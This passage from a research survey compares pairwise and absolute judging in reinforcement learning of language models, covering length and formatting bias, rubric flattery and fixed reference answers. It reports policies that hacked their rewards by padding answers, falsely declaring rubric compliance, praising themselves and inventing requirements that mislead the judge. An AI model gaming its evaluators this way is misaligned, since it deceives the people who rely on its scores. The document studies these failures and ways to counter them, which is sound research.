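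This doesn't restore a stable best answer. If three types of answer form a perfect cycle, they still take turns winning as the policy changes. The benefit is that the model doesn't have to impose an order the preferences lack. Normalizing each plane separately can also magnify small differences, since a plane in which the answers are nearly equal gets stretched to the same scale as the rest.

Umer and colleagues argue that scoring answers on several dimensions makes it harder to profit from exploiting just one. They prove that an answer's total advantage falls if its weighted losses in the other dimensions exceed its weighted gain in one. But this condition only restates the conclusion, so the proof doesn't show that real exploits meet it. An invented platform rule might raise an answer's standing in every dimension, and then neither the summed advantage nor the monitor would detect it.

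The AlpacaEval 2.0 results are more persuasive, at least about padding. All policies started from Llama 3 8B, and the preference models below have 8 billion parameters and were trained on the same dataset.

| Training method | Preference model | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | One score | 41.92 | 40.51 | 1,893 |
| GPRL | Several dimensions | 56.51 | 48.33 | 1,600 |
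| SPPO | One score | 42.55 | 40.92 | 1,948 |
| SPPO | Several dimensions | 39.45 | 41.64 | 2,385 |
| GPO | One score | 40.37 | 38.56 | 1,969 |
| GPO | Several dimensions | 38.98 | 41.54 | 3,249 |

GPRL won more often while writing shorter answers, so padding can't explain its success. SPPO and GPO, two older methods that train in rounds, wrote longer answers with the multidimensional preference model than with the one-score model. The multidimensional model therefore doesn't prevent padding by itself, and GPRL's advantage must come partly from how it uses the model. The paper attributes the advantage to resistance to reward hacking, but win rates and answer lengths can't show whether a policy has learned to deceive the evaluator in other ways.

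### When all answers share one prompt

A judge that ranks a group in one call has every answer in its context, so a claim in one answer could affect how it evaluates the others. The reversals in Tripathi's experiment are evidence that ordinary answers can have this effect.

The invented requirements from the gold-judge experiment would probably also work on a ranking judge, though none of the ranking experiments above tests this. If they did, a single answer with an invented requirement could discredit all seven others in its group in one call. It could also change how the judge orders those seven, for instance by leading it to favour one that happened to meet the requirement, which would distort the rewards of answers that contain no exploit.

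The other methods limit the claim's reach. In a group of eight, comparing every pair sets the answer making the claim against each of the others once, leaving 21 of the 28 comparisons unaffected. In a knockout, the claim affects only the matches its answer is in, though that answer may win all three. With a pivot, the claim usually affects one comparison out of seven, but it affects all seven if the trainer chooses its answer as the pivot. With absolute scoring, the judge doesn't see the claim when scoring the other answers, but may still believe it when scoring the answer that makes it.

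A simple test would be to take a fixed group of answers, add either a neutral answer or one with an invented requirement, and see how the judge's ranking of the original answers changes. Repeating the neutral condition several times would show how much of the change is random.

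## Whether the format decides how far length and formatting grow

Most policies already write longer answers or use bullet points now and then, so training can reinforce these habits from the first step. A more elaborate exploit, such as inventing a requirement, may take a policy a long time to discover. Supporters and critics of comparison agree that judges often favour long, well-formatted answers, but they disagree on whether comparison makes a policy's answers grow more than scoring does. Tripathi's experiments suggest that it might, since wordy rewrites changed the verdict about four times as often in comparisons as in scoring, but the experiments didn't involve training a policy.

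The arithmetic of GRPO makes the disagreement more precise. Let $L_i$ be the length of answer $i$, $\bar L$ the mean length in its group and $s_L$ the standard deviation of the lengths. Then

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,(L_i-\bar L) = c\, s_L$$

where $c$ is the correlation between reward and length within the group. The left side measures how strongly the update favours the group's longer answers. If the correlation is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 50 words, it equals 15 words, and if reward and length are unrelated, it is zero. The equation holds for scores, win rates and rankings alike. For groups with the same spread of lengths, comparison therefore favours longer answers more than scoring does only if its rewards follow length more closely. Part of any correlation may be legitimate, because some longer answers really are better.

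The training objective, as well as the judge, may cause answers to grow. GRPO's standard objective averages over the tokens of each answer, so a losing answer of 1,000 tokens is discouraged half as much per token as a losing answer of 500. Among winning answers, the same averaging favours the shorter ones. Both effects occur in every judging format.

### Growth under absolute scores

Concern about length arose early with preference reward models, which read one answer at a time. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) scored 4,000 answers with such a model and found that longer ones tended to get much higher scores.

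The same problem appears in GRPO training. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained small Qwen2.5 models to answer open-ended questions, with a prompt that asked for concise answers. Some runs used a 3-billion-parameter preference reward model, and others used PrefBERT, a much smaller scorer trained on five-point ratings that compares each answer with a reference answer. GPT-4 rated the two resulting 3-billion-parameter policies almost equally, at 3.99 and 3.98 out of 5. But the paper reports that human evaluation showed that policies trained with the preference reward model tended to write overly verbose answers, and that GPT-4's bias toward long answers had probably inflated their ratings.

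Both scorers rated one of the policy's answers at a time, so the judging format can't explain why one of them encouraged more verbosity. The preference reward model was trained on choices between two answers, and those choices may have favoured longer ones. The reference answer may also have served as a guide to length for PrefBERT.

Judges also tend to prefer formatted answers. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that judges preferred with those they rejected. In conversations judged by people, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160, and 7.6% of preferred answers contained bold text, against 4.5% of rejected ones. In AlpacaEval data judged by GPT-4, preferred answers averaged 325 words and rejected ones 239, and 42.8% of preferred answers contained bold text, against 16.8% of rejected ones.

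Stronger models may write longer answers with more formatting, so Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of formatting separately. For each formatting feature, they took 200 answers that contained it and removed it from a copy of each. The table shows how often a judge preferred the version with the feature, counting ties as half a win, so 50 means no preference.

| Judge | Reads | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links |
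|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise model, Llama 3 8B | Two answers | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 84.8 |
| FsfairX, Llama 3 8B | One answer | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 |
| ArmoRM, Llama 3 8B | One answer | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 |
| OffsetBias, Llama 3 8B | One answer | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 |

The pairwise model preferred the formatted version for all five features. The scoring models all preferred the version with bold text and the version without exclamation marks, but their preferences on the other features varied widely, and FsfairX preferred the version without emojis far more often than not. This fits the claim that comparison encourages formatting, but the models may differ in their training data as well as their judging format. The percentages also don't measure how strong a preference is, since even a tiny bonus for bold text would make a scoring model prefer the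 bold version every time.

A reward model can learn to prefer formatting from very few labels. Zhang and colleagues removed all examples with lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. It preferred the version with a list in 51% of pairs. Adding examples in which only the preferred answer had a list raised this to 77.5%, though they made up 0.7% of the dataset, or at most about 500 examples. For bold text, the same proportion of added examples raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%. When the researchers used biased reward models to choose answers for direct preference optimization, the trained Llama 3 policy used more bold text and lists. Those reward models score one answer at a time, so formatting can also grow under absolute scoring.

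These judges date from 2024 or earlier. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and verdict in 21 judges, some of them newer models, so some judges may now put less pressure on policies to write longer answers.

### How pairwise rewards control length

In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with the help of its own verdicts. The model writes four answers to each prompt and compares every pair four times, twice in each order. It also trains as a judge, earning a reward when a verdict agrees with the overall ranking of the four answers. If most of its verdicts favour longer answers, this reward could strengthen that preference.

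The judging prompts for summaries and stories told the model not to let length influence its verdict, and conciseness was one of the criteria for summaries. Ou and colleagues nevertheless added a length control to the reward. With four answers and four comparisons per pair, each group has 24 comparisons, and answer $i$ receives

$$R_i = \frac{1}{24}\sum_{\text{valid wins of } i}\frac{\text{length of the losing answer}}{\text{length of answer } i}$$

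A win is valid only if the winner's length is between 0.8 and 1.2 times the loser's. If the losing answer has 500 tokens, a winner with 450 tokens receives 1.11 points before the division by 24, one with 550 receives 0.91, and one with 650 receives nothing.

An answer that is much longer or much shorter than all the others in its group can't earn any reward, however good it is, so the rule favours answers close to the group's usual length. When one answer is longer than another by slightly more than the upper limit allows, only the shorter one can earn a reward. For example, if two answers have 500 and 610 tokens, a win counts only if it goes to the 500-token answer.

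The rule also determines how much preference for length it can offset. Suppose one answer is $k$ times as long as the other, with $k$ below 1.2, and wins with probability $p$. Its expected reward exceeds the shorter answer's if

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > k^2$$

An answer 10% longer therefore has to win about 55% of comparisons to come out ahead, and one nearly 20% longer has to win about 59%. If the judge prefers longer answers more often than that, answers can still grow in small steps.

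In the summarization experiment, the average length passed 1,000 tokens within a few iterations without the length control, but stayed around 600 with it. The length instructions in the prompt were evidently not enough on their own. Ou and colleagues tested this only on summaries and don't report how good the longer ones were. They also didn't run the same training with individually scored answers, so the experiment shows that comparison can lengthen answers quickly, but not that scoring would have lengthened them less.

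Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, penalize length more directly. Their policy plays a character and writes eight answers per prompt. The trainer divides these into four random pairs, and the judge compares each pair in both orders. If the two verdicts disagree, the trainer discards the pair. Otherwise the answers receive

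$$R_{\text{winner}} = \gamma\,\frac{L_{\min}}{L_i}, \qquad R_{\text{loser}} = -\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive constant and $L_{\min}$ is the length of the shortest winner in the group. The shortest winner receives the full reward, and a winner twice as long receives half.

The formula does not use the losing answers' lengths. Suppose the four winners have 100, 200, 400 and 400 tokens. Without a separate reward for diversity, their advantages are +1.60, +0.96, +0.64 and +0.64, and every loser gets −0.96. The 400-token winners are still reinforced, though they are four times as long as the shortest winner, and a short losing answer is discouraged as much as a long one. If the judge always chose the longer answer in a pair, training would still favour the longer answer.

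Cao and colleagues don't test whether the length factor works. Their ablations remove the pairwise preferences or the diversity reward but never the length factor alone, and they don't report average answer lengths. Their sample answers give some reason to doubt that it works. In one example, a user asks each policy, playing an emperor, which behaviour counts as immoral. The policy trained with GRPO on absolute scores answers in two or three short sentences. The pairwise-trained policy lists and explains several vices, adds stage directions, and in one case writes more than ten times as much.

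Both judges' prompts called for concise answers. The diversity reward may explain much of the difference, because it is higher for answers whose meaning is far from their subgroup's average, and a longer answer has more room to differ. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate expressiveness, so the examples may not be typical.

### Answer lengths under both formats

Ou and colleagues report lengths for SERL and the methods it was compared with, which allows a rough comparison of the formats. All the policies started from Qwen3-8B and learned from their own verdicts. Online DPO compares two answers and trains on the choice straight away. Self-Rewarding scores answers individually and uses the scores to form training pairs for each round. Meta-Rewarding does the same but also trains the model as a judge. The paper doesn't give a unit for the lengths, but its sample outputs suggest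 they are in characters.

| Training method | Judging format | Summaries | Stories | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,066 | 1,369 | 3,100 |
| Online DPO | Pairwise | 1,797 | 1,767 | 3,429 |
| Self-Rewarding | Absolute | 922 | 1,887 | 3,074 |
| Meta-Rewarding | Absolute | 1,441 | 2,189 | 3,081 |
| SERL | Pairwise, with length control | 1,190 | 1,654 | 3,017 |

Without length control, comparison (Online DPO) produced the longest summaries, 69% longer than the starting model's. Meta-Rewarding made summaries 35% longer, while Self-Rewarding made them 14% shorter. Online DPO's extra length doesn't seem to have improved its summaries, since GPT-4o slightly preferred SERL's much shorter ones, with 86 wins, 55 losses and 159 ties.

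For stories, the order was reversed. Comparison lengthened them by 29%, while the two methods that score answers individually lengthened them by 38% and 60%. If the reported lengths are in characters, Meta-Rewarding's stories ran to well over 300 words, although the prompt had asked for about 200. On AlpacaEval, comparison lengthened answers by 11%, while scoring hardly changed their length.

These differences can't be attributed to the judging format alone. Online DPO updates the policy continuously, while the other two baselines train in rounds, and their answer lengths vary from round to round. The average length of Meta-Rewarding's AlpacaEval answers, for instance, fell from 3,081 after the first round to 2,617 after the fourth.

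In Jia's creative-writing experiment, the pairwise-trained policy wrote much shorter answers than the score-trained one, though this experiment didn't isolate the format either. The two experiments don't consistently show that comparison lengthens answers more than scoring does. The effect seems to depend on the task and the rest of the training method.

### Benchmark scores with and without style control

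The gold-judge experiment offers another way to compare the two formats. Liu and colleagues don't report how long their policies' answers were, but they do report Arena-Hard scores both with and without style control. This correction uses a regression to estimate how much of a model's success comes from the length of its answers and from formatting such as headings, bold text and lists. In simplified form,

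$$P(\text{model beats baseline}) = \sigma\big(a + w \cdot (\text{model's style} - \text{baseline's style})\big)$$

where $a$ is the model's strength and $w$ contains a weight for each style feature. The corrected score depends only on $a$, so it estimates how often the model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. If a model's score rises when the correction is removed, its answers have more of the features that tend to win.

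| Model | Creative writing: with / without | Hard prompts: with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pairwise-trained | 90.8 / 99.2 | 86.2 / 97.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, absolute-trained | 89.6 / 85.6 | 39.1 / 34.4 |
| o3 | 92.4 / 89.3 | 86.8 / 80.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 / 88.8 | 55.9 / 70.1 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | 4.2 / 35.3 | 4.0 / 28.2 |

Removing the correction raised the pairwise-trained policy's scores and lowered the absolute-trained policy's. Both policies started from the same Llama model, so this difference must have arisen during training. The difference suggests that the pairwise-trained policy learned to rely more on length and formatting than the absolute-trained policy did, although the judges' prompts in both formats specified that an answer should contain no more than the user had asked for.

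The rise is larger than it looks, because scores near 100 have little room to increase. On creative writing, the pairwise-trained policy's odds of winning are about 10 to 1 with the correction and 124 to 1 without it, a twelvefold increase. The odds of OpenThinker2-32B, an open reasoning model, increase by about the same factor, so a large shift is possible without this kind of training. The absolute-trained policy's decline isn't unusual either, since o3's scores also fall.

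Style is also hard to separate from deception in the pairwise-trained policy's answers. In the example Liu and colleagues print, a user asks for a short script that takes screenshots from a video. The policy gives the script three times, under headings that introduce invented instructions, supposed outputs and favourable assessments. It also adds dozens of lines announcing the end of the text. These additions make the answer longer and more heavily formatted, so the correction would attribute part of the answer's effect to style. But the headings may have helped mainly by making the invented instructions look like part of the user's request. The regression also applies the same weights to every model, and those weights may not suit such unusual answers.

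The two policies' judges also differed in size, so the result doesn't prove that comparison taught the pairwise-trained policy to exploit style. That policy still won about 91% of creative-writing comparisons and 86% of those on hard prompts after the correction for style, so style doesn't account for most of its success.

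## Whether rubrics invite flattery, and whether comparison prevents it

A rubric specifies what the judge should look for, so it should leave less room for rewarding length and polish. But a judge using a rubric also rewards answers that only appear to meet its criteria. Flattery of the rubric is anything in an answer that earns credit under the criteria, or the judge's goodwill, without making the answer more useful. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the broader term "rubric exploitation" for answers that score well on the criteria while violating their spirit.

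Flattery can take the form of

- naming a criterion without meeting it, as in "here is a vivid comparison" with no comparison after it,
- declaring that the answer is correct or meets every requirement,
- praising the user or the question,
- adding material because a criterion rewards its presence, such as a warning nobody needs.

The policy can learn any of these habits without seeing the rubric, as long as answers with the habit score above their group's average.

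### A full score for the worse answer

Suppose the judge marks the explanation of the tides for a ten-year-old against five criteria, each worth one point:

1. It says that the Moon's gravity causes the tides.
2. It explains why most coasts have two high tides a day.
3. It uses an everyday comparison.
4. It mentions the Sun's part.
5. It advises checking tide times before a trip to the beach.

A concise answer meets the first three criteria in four correct sentences and scores 3/5. A padded answer meets all five and scores 5/5, but it is three times as long, opens by praising the question and falsely claims that the Moon raises the water in a swimming pool by several centimetres. The judge applied the rubric correctly, since no criterion covers length, praise or false statements. In a group of these two answers, GRPO gives the padded one an advantage of +1 and the concise one −1.

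One could add a sixth criterion, worth $w$ points, for containing no false statements. The concise answer then scores $(3+w)/(5+w)$ and the padded one $5/(5+w)$, so the concise answer wins only if $w$ is greater than 2. The new criterion must therefore be worth more than 2/7 of the total points, or about 29%.

A third answer might only claim to cover the Moon's role, the two daily high tides and an everyday comparison, without explaining anything. A careful judge would give it no points, but a careless one would give it 3/5, as much as the concise answer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures this carelessness as the share of criteria that the training judge credits and a stronger judge rejects. More careful judging wouldn't lower the padded answer's score, because the rubric itself is at fault. *CARE* (2026) distinguishes two such faults. A criterion may have a loophole and need rewriting, or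 the rubric may need a new criterion for a bad habit that it doesn't cover.

### Answers that grade themselves

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found a policy that had learned to claim its answers were compliant. They trained Qwen2.5 models on scientific questions, with Qwen3-32B scoring one answer at a time against a rubric. Before reinforcement learning, this policy had been trained to imitate answers that a larger model wrote with access to the rubric. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for phrases that signal such claims flagged 75.2% of its answers.

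On a task that asked for a derivation in statistical physics, one policy wrote that it had presented the derivation, that the answer was "at least 7000 words long" and that it met the rubric criteria. The judge gave this response full marks. Another policy's answer, which set out the equations, received 0.648.

The researchers then told the same judge to regrade the flagged answers without giving credit for mere claims of correctness or compliance. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The judge could evidently recognize many of the empty claims once told to discount them. But the policy didn't train against the stricter instruction, so the result doesn't show how long the instruction would have remained effective during training.

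A second policy went through the same reinforcement learning after a different first stage, in which it wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token. The phrase search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading barely changed its score. The same judge scored both policies' answers individually, so the format can't explain why only one policy learned to flatter the judge.

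Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiments with fixed bonuses show how quickly a policy learns such habits once they raise its reward. A Qwen3.5-27B judge scored the answers of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy against a rubric, and the bonus was worth 0.5. The researchers counted hacking as starting at the step when the bonus had clearly inflated the reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. The table compares the results for health advice and instruction following.

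| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction following | Health advice |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Good wishes to the user | No hacking | Step 68 |
| Praise of its own answer | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| A particular format | Step 301 | No hacking |

Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most damage. On the health benchmark, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a policy trained without a bonus scored 47.4. The policy that learned to wish users well scored 43.2, and the one that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, well below the untrained model. These runs don't show that rubrics encourage praise on their own, because the researchers added the bonus themselves.

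### Gaps that careful judging leaves open

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI tried to separate careless judging from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. In each subject, they trained one policy against a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another against a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). The judge marked each criterion as met or unmet. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 later marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

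Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

Many of the wrong credits went to answers that touched on a criterion without meeting it. In 32.9% of 53,447 cases, the answer met only some of a criterion's several requirements, and in 21.1% it was merely on the right topic. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the mix of errors was almost the same.

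Quality declined even with the strong judge. The researchers compared the medical policy trained with this judge against the untrained model on 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them. The table gives the panel's average ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

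| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics put too much weight on what to include and too little on what to avoid. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, made up 90.2% of the weight. Criteria against errors and other faults made up 8.6%, far less than the 29% needed in the tides example. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

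Safety disclaimers are the clearest example of the problem. The share of criteria asking for a disclaimer that the policy met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, but its safety rating fell slightly.

Its answers also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims (correlation 0.20), but the proportion of false claims hardly changed (−0.01). The extra errors therefore seem to come from making more claims rather than less reliable ones. That would still lower the correctness rating, because the judges' correctness scale counted errors.

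The researchers found a milder decline on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. They connect this with HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics, in which criteria against faults carry 22.5% of the weight. But the policy never trained on those rubrics, and the judges who gave the ratings didn't see them, so the balance can't explain why the ratings fell less. It may explain why judgments with and without rubrics agreed more often on HealthBench (58.5% of prompts with a clear winner under both, against 27.8%).

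The split between the two kinds of judging may not be due to comparison, because the format and the criteria changed together. The judges without rubrics read both answers side by side, while the rubric prompt covered one answer at a time. But "rubric-free" is a slightly misleading name, since the prompt told these judges to rate conciseness, count false claims and mark down a long list with several errors against a shorter, accurate answer. Those criteria alone could explain the split. The study also had only one run per setting and no human readers for this comparison.

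### Rules against praise in both formats

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with absolute scoring in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using more than 10,000 rubrics, combining the scores on separate criteria into one reward. Early in training, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria without really improving.

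The researchers examined answers with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the tricks into types and wrote an extra rubric against them for the later stages. Their system also allows a veto: an answer that fails a critical criterion, such as a check for reward hacking, loses its credit on all the others. In the tides example, a veto on false statements would reduce the padded answer's score to zero, even if the rubric gave accuracy little weight. Huang and colleagues report that the extra rubric prevented sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer.

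Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, had answers judged by comparison but still wrote rules against flattery. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model judges its own answers by comparing them in pairs under a set of rubrics and ranking them. Two rules are meant to eliminate reward hacking. One forbids opening with a compliment to the user or the question, and the other targets any sentence or clause explaining why the answer is good or how it fulfils the request. A more general criterion discourages flattery anywhere in the answer.

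For instructions where compliance had to be checked, Kimi K2's training included a separate test for answers that falsely claimed to comply. It also penalized answers that exceeded a token limit, which discouraged very long answers without relying on the judge. The developers evidently didn't expect comparison alone to deal with praise, false claims and padding. We can't tell from their rules how often these habits appeared, or whether scoring would have produced more of them.

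The developers also admit that their rubrics may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous. They blame the preference for a single clear answer and the rules against self-assessment, which also penalize disclaimers and phrases such as "I might be wrong". The two rules as printed mention only praise and justification, not hedging. As a result of these penalties and the preference for one answer, the model may overstate its certainty. Comparison could make this worse, since Tripathi found that assertive rewording changed verdicts far more often in comparisons than in scoring.

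### What a second answer lets the judge see

Seeing both answers makes little difference if the judge must apply a fixed list to each. *Focal Reward* (2026) uses such a hybrid, in which the judge reads both answers, presented in both orders, but scores each one against every criterion. The padded explanation of the tides would still get 5/5 and the concise one 3/5, so the padded one would win the comparison.

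A judge comparing two answers can go beyond the listed criteria if allowed to. In *Open Rubric System* (2026), the judge looks for differences between the answers and builds its criteria from them. It also checks for serious violations of factuality, safety and the user's instructions. Such a judge could penalise the claim about swimming pools even though nobody had written a criterion about them, but it could also count the unnecessary beach advice in the padded answer's favour.

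Comparison may expose an empty declaration of compliance if the other answer does what the declaration only claims. Pairs in which only one answer has a declaration become less common once most answers contain one. If 75.2% of a policy's answers declared themselves compliant, and the answers in a group were independent, only 37% of pairs would have a declaration in just one answer, while 57% would have one in both. Comparison should therefore be most useful while such declarations are still rare, provided that the judge then prefers the answer without one.

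It is unclear whether comparison prevents flattery. In Jia's writing experiment, the pairwise-trained policy wrote far less than the score-trained one about how well its answer met the request. But the pairwise-trained policy in the gold-judge experiment praised itself repeatedly. In Tripathi's study, extremely polite rewording changed verdicts more often when judges compared answers than when they scored them.

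The bonus experiments also give mixed evidence. After training on instruction following, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, which uses pairwise judging, and the policy trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Yet self-praise had lowered the score on an instruction-following benchmark from 33.3 to 23.7. After training on health advice, the policy trained without a bonus scored higher on Arena-Hard, 10.6 against 8.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that some exploits match the preferences of pairwise judges.

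Comparison is safer when a separate check has already verified the substance. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a software agent compares two of its own attempts under a rubric only if both have passed all the tests, which rules out attempts that merely claim success. The agent's verdicts agreed moderately well with those of an outside judge, Kimi K2.5, scoring about 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement fell somewhat in late training, though the agent's performance continued to improve.

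### The format or the missing criteria

Most of this evidence suggests that incomplete rubrics and lenient judging matter more than the format. Adding one instruction, without changing the format, halved the score of the policy that declared its answers compliant. In Scale's experiment, a stronger judge removed most of the wrong credit, and the remaining decline is consistent with what the rubrics left out. Kimi K2's developers added rules against praise and self-justification to a system that already compared answers. However, no two of these policies differed only in format, so comparison could still have an effect.

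Supporters of comparison can reply that every rubric will have gaps, because rubric writers can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it could mislead. A judge that sees two answers may detect a false claim in one because the other contradicts it, even if no criterion covers the subject. That cue is missing when a judge applies a fixed list to a single answer.

But a rubric can include broad criteria against errors and padding, as the instructions for Scale's "rubric-free" judges did, and give them enough weight to matter. Comparing answers can also help to write the criteria, even when the reward doesn't come from a comparison. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a model compares two answers, looks for signs that either is gaming the rubric, and proposes new criteria. A judge can then apply these to one answer at a time. About 7.7% of the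 criteria the model produced fell into a category covering substance and the prevention of gaming.

*RubricArmor* (2026) argues for repairing a rubric's defects before training starts, because measures that act only during training leave those defects in place. But such repairs can't cover habits that nobody has anticipated. Huang and colleagues, for example, could write their extra rubric only after seeing which of the policy's habits it needed to forbid.

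## What happens once the policy outperforms its reference answers

A rubric or reference answer usually stays the same during training, while the policy's answers change. Suppose a stronger model has written a reference explanation of the tides, and the trainer rewards the policy whenever the judge prefers the policy's explanation. Early on, the policy nearly always loses. Later it wins about half the time, and eventually it nearly always wins. Either its answers have improved or it has learned to mislead the judge, as the policies that beat GPT-4o in the gold-judge experiment did. From then on, comparing an answer with the reference gives the trainer almost no information about that answer.

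How much it matters that the policy outperforms its reference answers depends on the standard its answers are measured against, which is separate from the judging format. An absolute score measures an answer on the judge's own scale, which has a maximum. A comparison with a fixed reference measures it against a text that doesn't change. A win rate within the group measures it against the policy's other current answers, so the standard rises as the policy improves. Trainers can combine standards and formats in different ways. For example, a pairwise judge can compare an answer with a reference or with another answer in the group, and a program can subtract a reference's absolute score from the answer's.

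### How a fixed reference loses its signal

Let $g$ be an answer's lead over the reference according to the judge, and let $p$ be its chance of winning. With the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry objective,

$$p = \sigma(g), \qquad \frac{dp}{dg} = p(1-p)$$

A small improvement in an answer raises its chance $p$ of beating the reference at a rate of $p(1-p)$. This rate peaks at 0.25, when the answer and the reference are equally good, and approaches zero as the policy's answers improve beyond the reference.

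If the judge only declares wins and losses, the policy learns nothing from a group of eight answers that all win, because they all get the same reward. *Tempo-Zero* (2026), a method for training models to reason about video, leaves such groups out of the update. If each answer wins independently with probability $p$, all eight win with probability $p^8$.

| Chance of winning | Slope | Groups of eight in which every answer wins |
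|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 92% |

The share of wasted groups is even higher if some prompts are easier than others. A policy that always wins on half the prompts and wins 80% of the time on the rest has an average win rate of 90%, but 58% of its groups contain only winners.

When seven answers in a group beat the reference and one loses, GRPO gives each winner an advantage of +0.38 and the loser −2.65. Late in training, when most answers win, the policy learns mainly from its rare losses. This is useful if the losing answers contain real errors, but if the judge rejected them for lacking a heading, the policy learns to add headings.

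A judge that outputs a probability of winning, instead of only a verdict, avoids most exact ties. Answers with probabilities of 0.985 and 0.990 still get different scores, and GRPO magnifies the difference, as it does whenever scores are close together.

### Too lenient alone, too strict beside a teacher

The same arithmetic applies when a policy is far worse than its reference, except that the policy loses comparisons instead of winning them. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, encountered both problems while training models to write research reports from web searches, first when the policy outperformed its reference and soon after when it was far worse.

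Xie and colleagues first had the judge score each report alone, marking every rubric criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1. The total was close to the maximum in about half of all cases, so it barely separated good reports from poor ones. They suspect that the judge was generous because it had nothing to compare a report with. This leniency would be enough to explain the inflated scores without any reward hacking.

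A teacher model then wrote a report for each question, and the judge declared whether the policy's report won, tied or lost against it. The policy's early reports lost nearly every comparison, and the rewards collapsed towards zero. If a policy wins 1% of its comparisons and never ties, all eight answers in a group lose 92% of the time.

In the final design, the judge reads both reports and gives each a score from 0 to 10 on every criterion. Weighted totals between 0 and 1 then determine the policy's share:

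$$\text{share} = \frac{J_{\text{policy}}}{J_{\text{policy}} + J_{\text{reference}}}$$

A share of 0.5 means the reports are equally good. The trainer converts shares into five reward levels so small fluctuations in the judge's scores matter less. The middle column shows what each level requires if the reference's total is 0.80.

| Share | Policy's total | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 0.80 or more | 1 |
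| 0.475 to 0.5 | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.45 to 0.475 | 0.65 to 0.72 | 0.5 |
| 0.425 to 0.45 | 0.59 to 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Below 0.425 | Below 0.59 | 0 |

A report can now earn some reward without beating the reference, which solves the problem at the lower end. At the upper end, the reward is capped at the reference's level, so a report earns nothing extra for exceeding the reference, whether it is much better or uses an exploit.

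A citation check supplies up to a quarter of the total reward. Once every report in a group matches the reference, only this check separates their rewards. If between 90% and 96% of the citations in each report pass, the total rewards lie between 0.975 and 0.99, and GRPO magnifies the gaps. The policy might respond by checking its sources more carefully or by citing only claims that are easy to support.

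### Whether anchors withstand changing answers

Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, are more optimistic about fixed references, which they call anchors. They argue that a judge comparing an answer with an anchor doesn't need a well-calibrated scale, so it should work better when answers no longer resemble its training data. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the reward is the average of the two probabilities it assigns to the policy's answer being better, so an answer identical to its anchor gets exactly 0.5.

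One test compared a pairwise judge with a scoring judge trained on the same kind of preferences, and measured the percentage of cases in which each agreed with the labels.

| Test data | Pairwise judge | Scoring judge |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 69.5 | 65.8 |
| Unfamiliar prompts | 74.4 | 70.9 |
| RewardBench | 91.0 | 91.3 |

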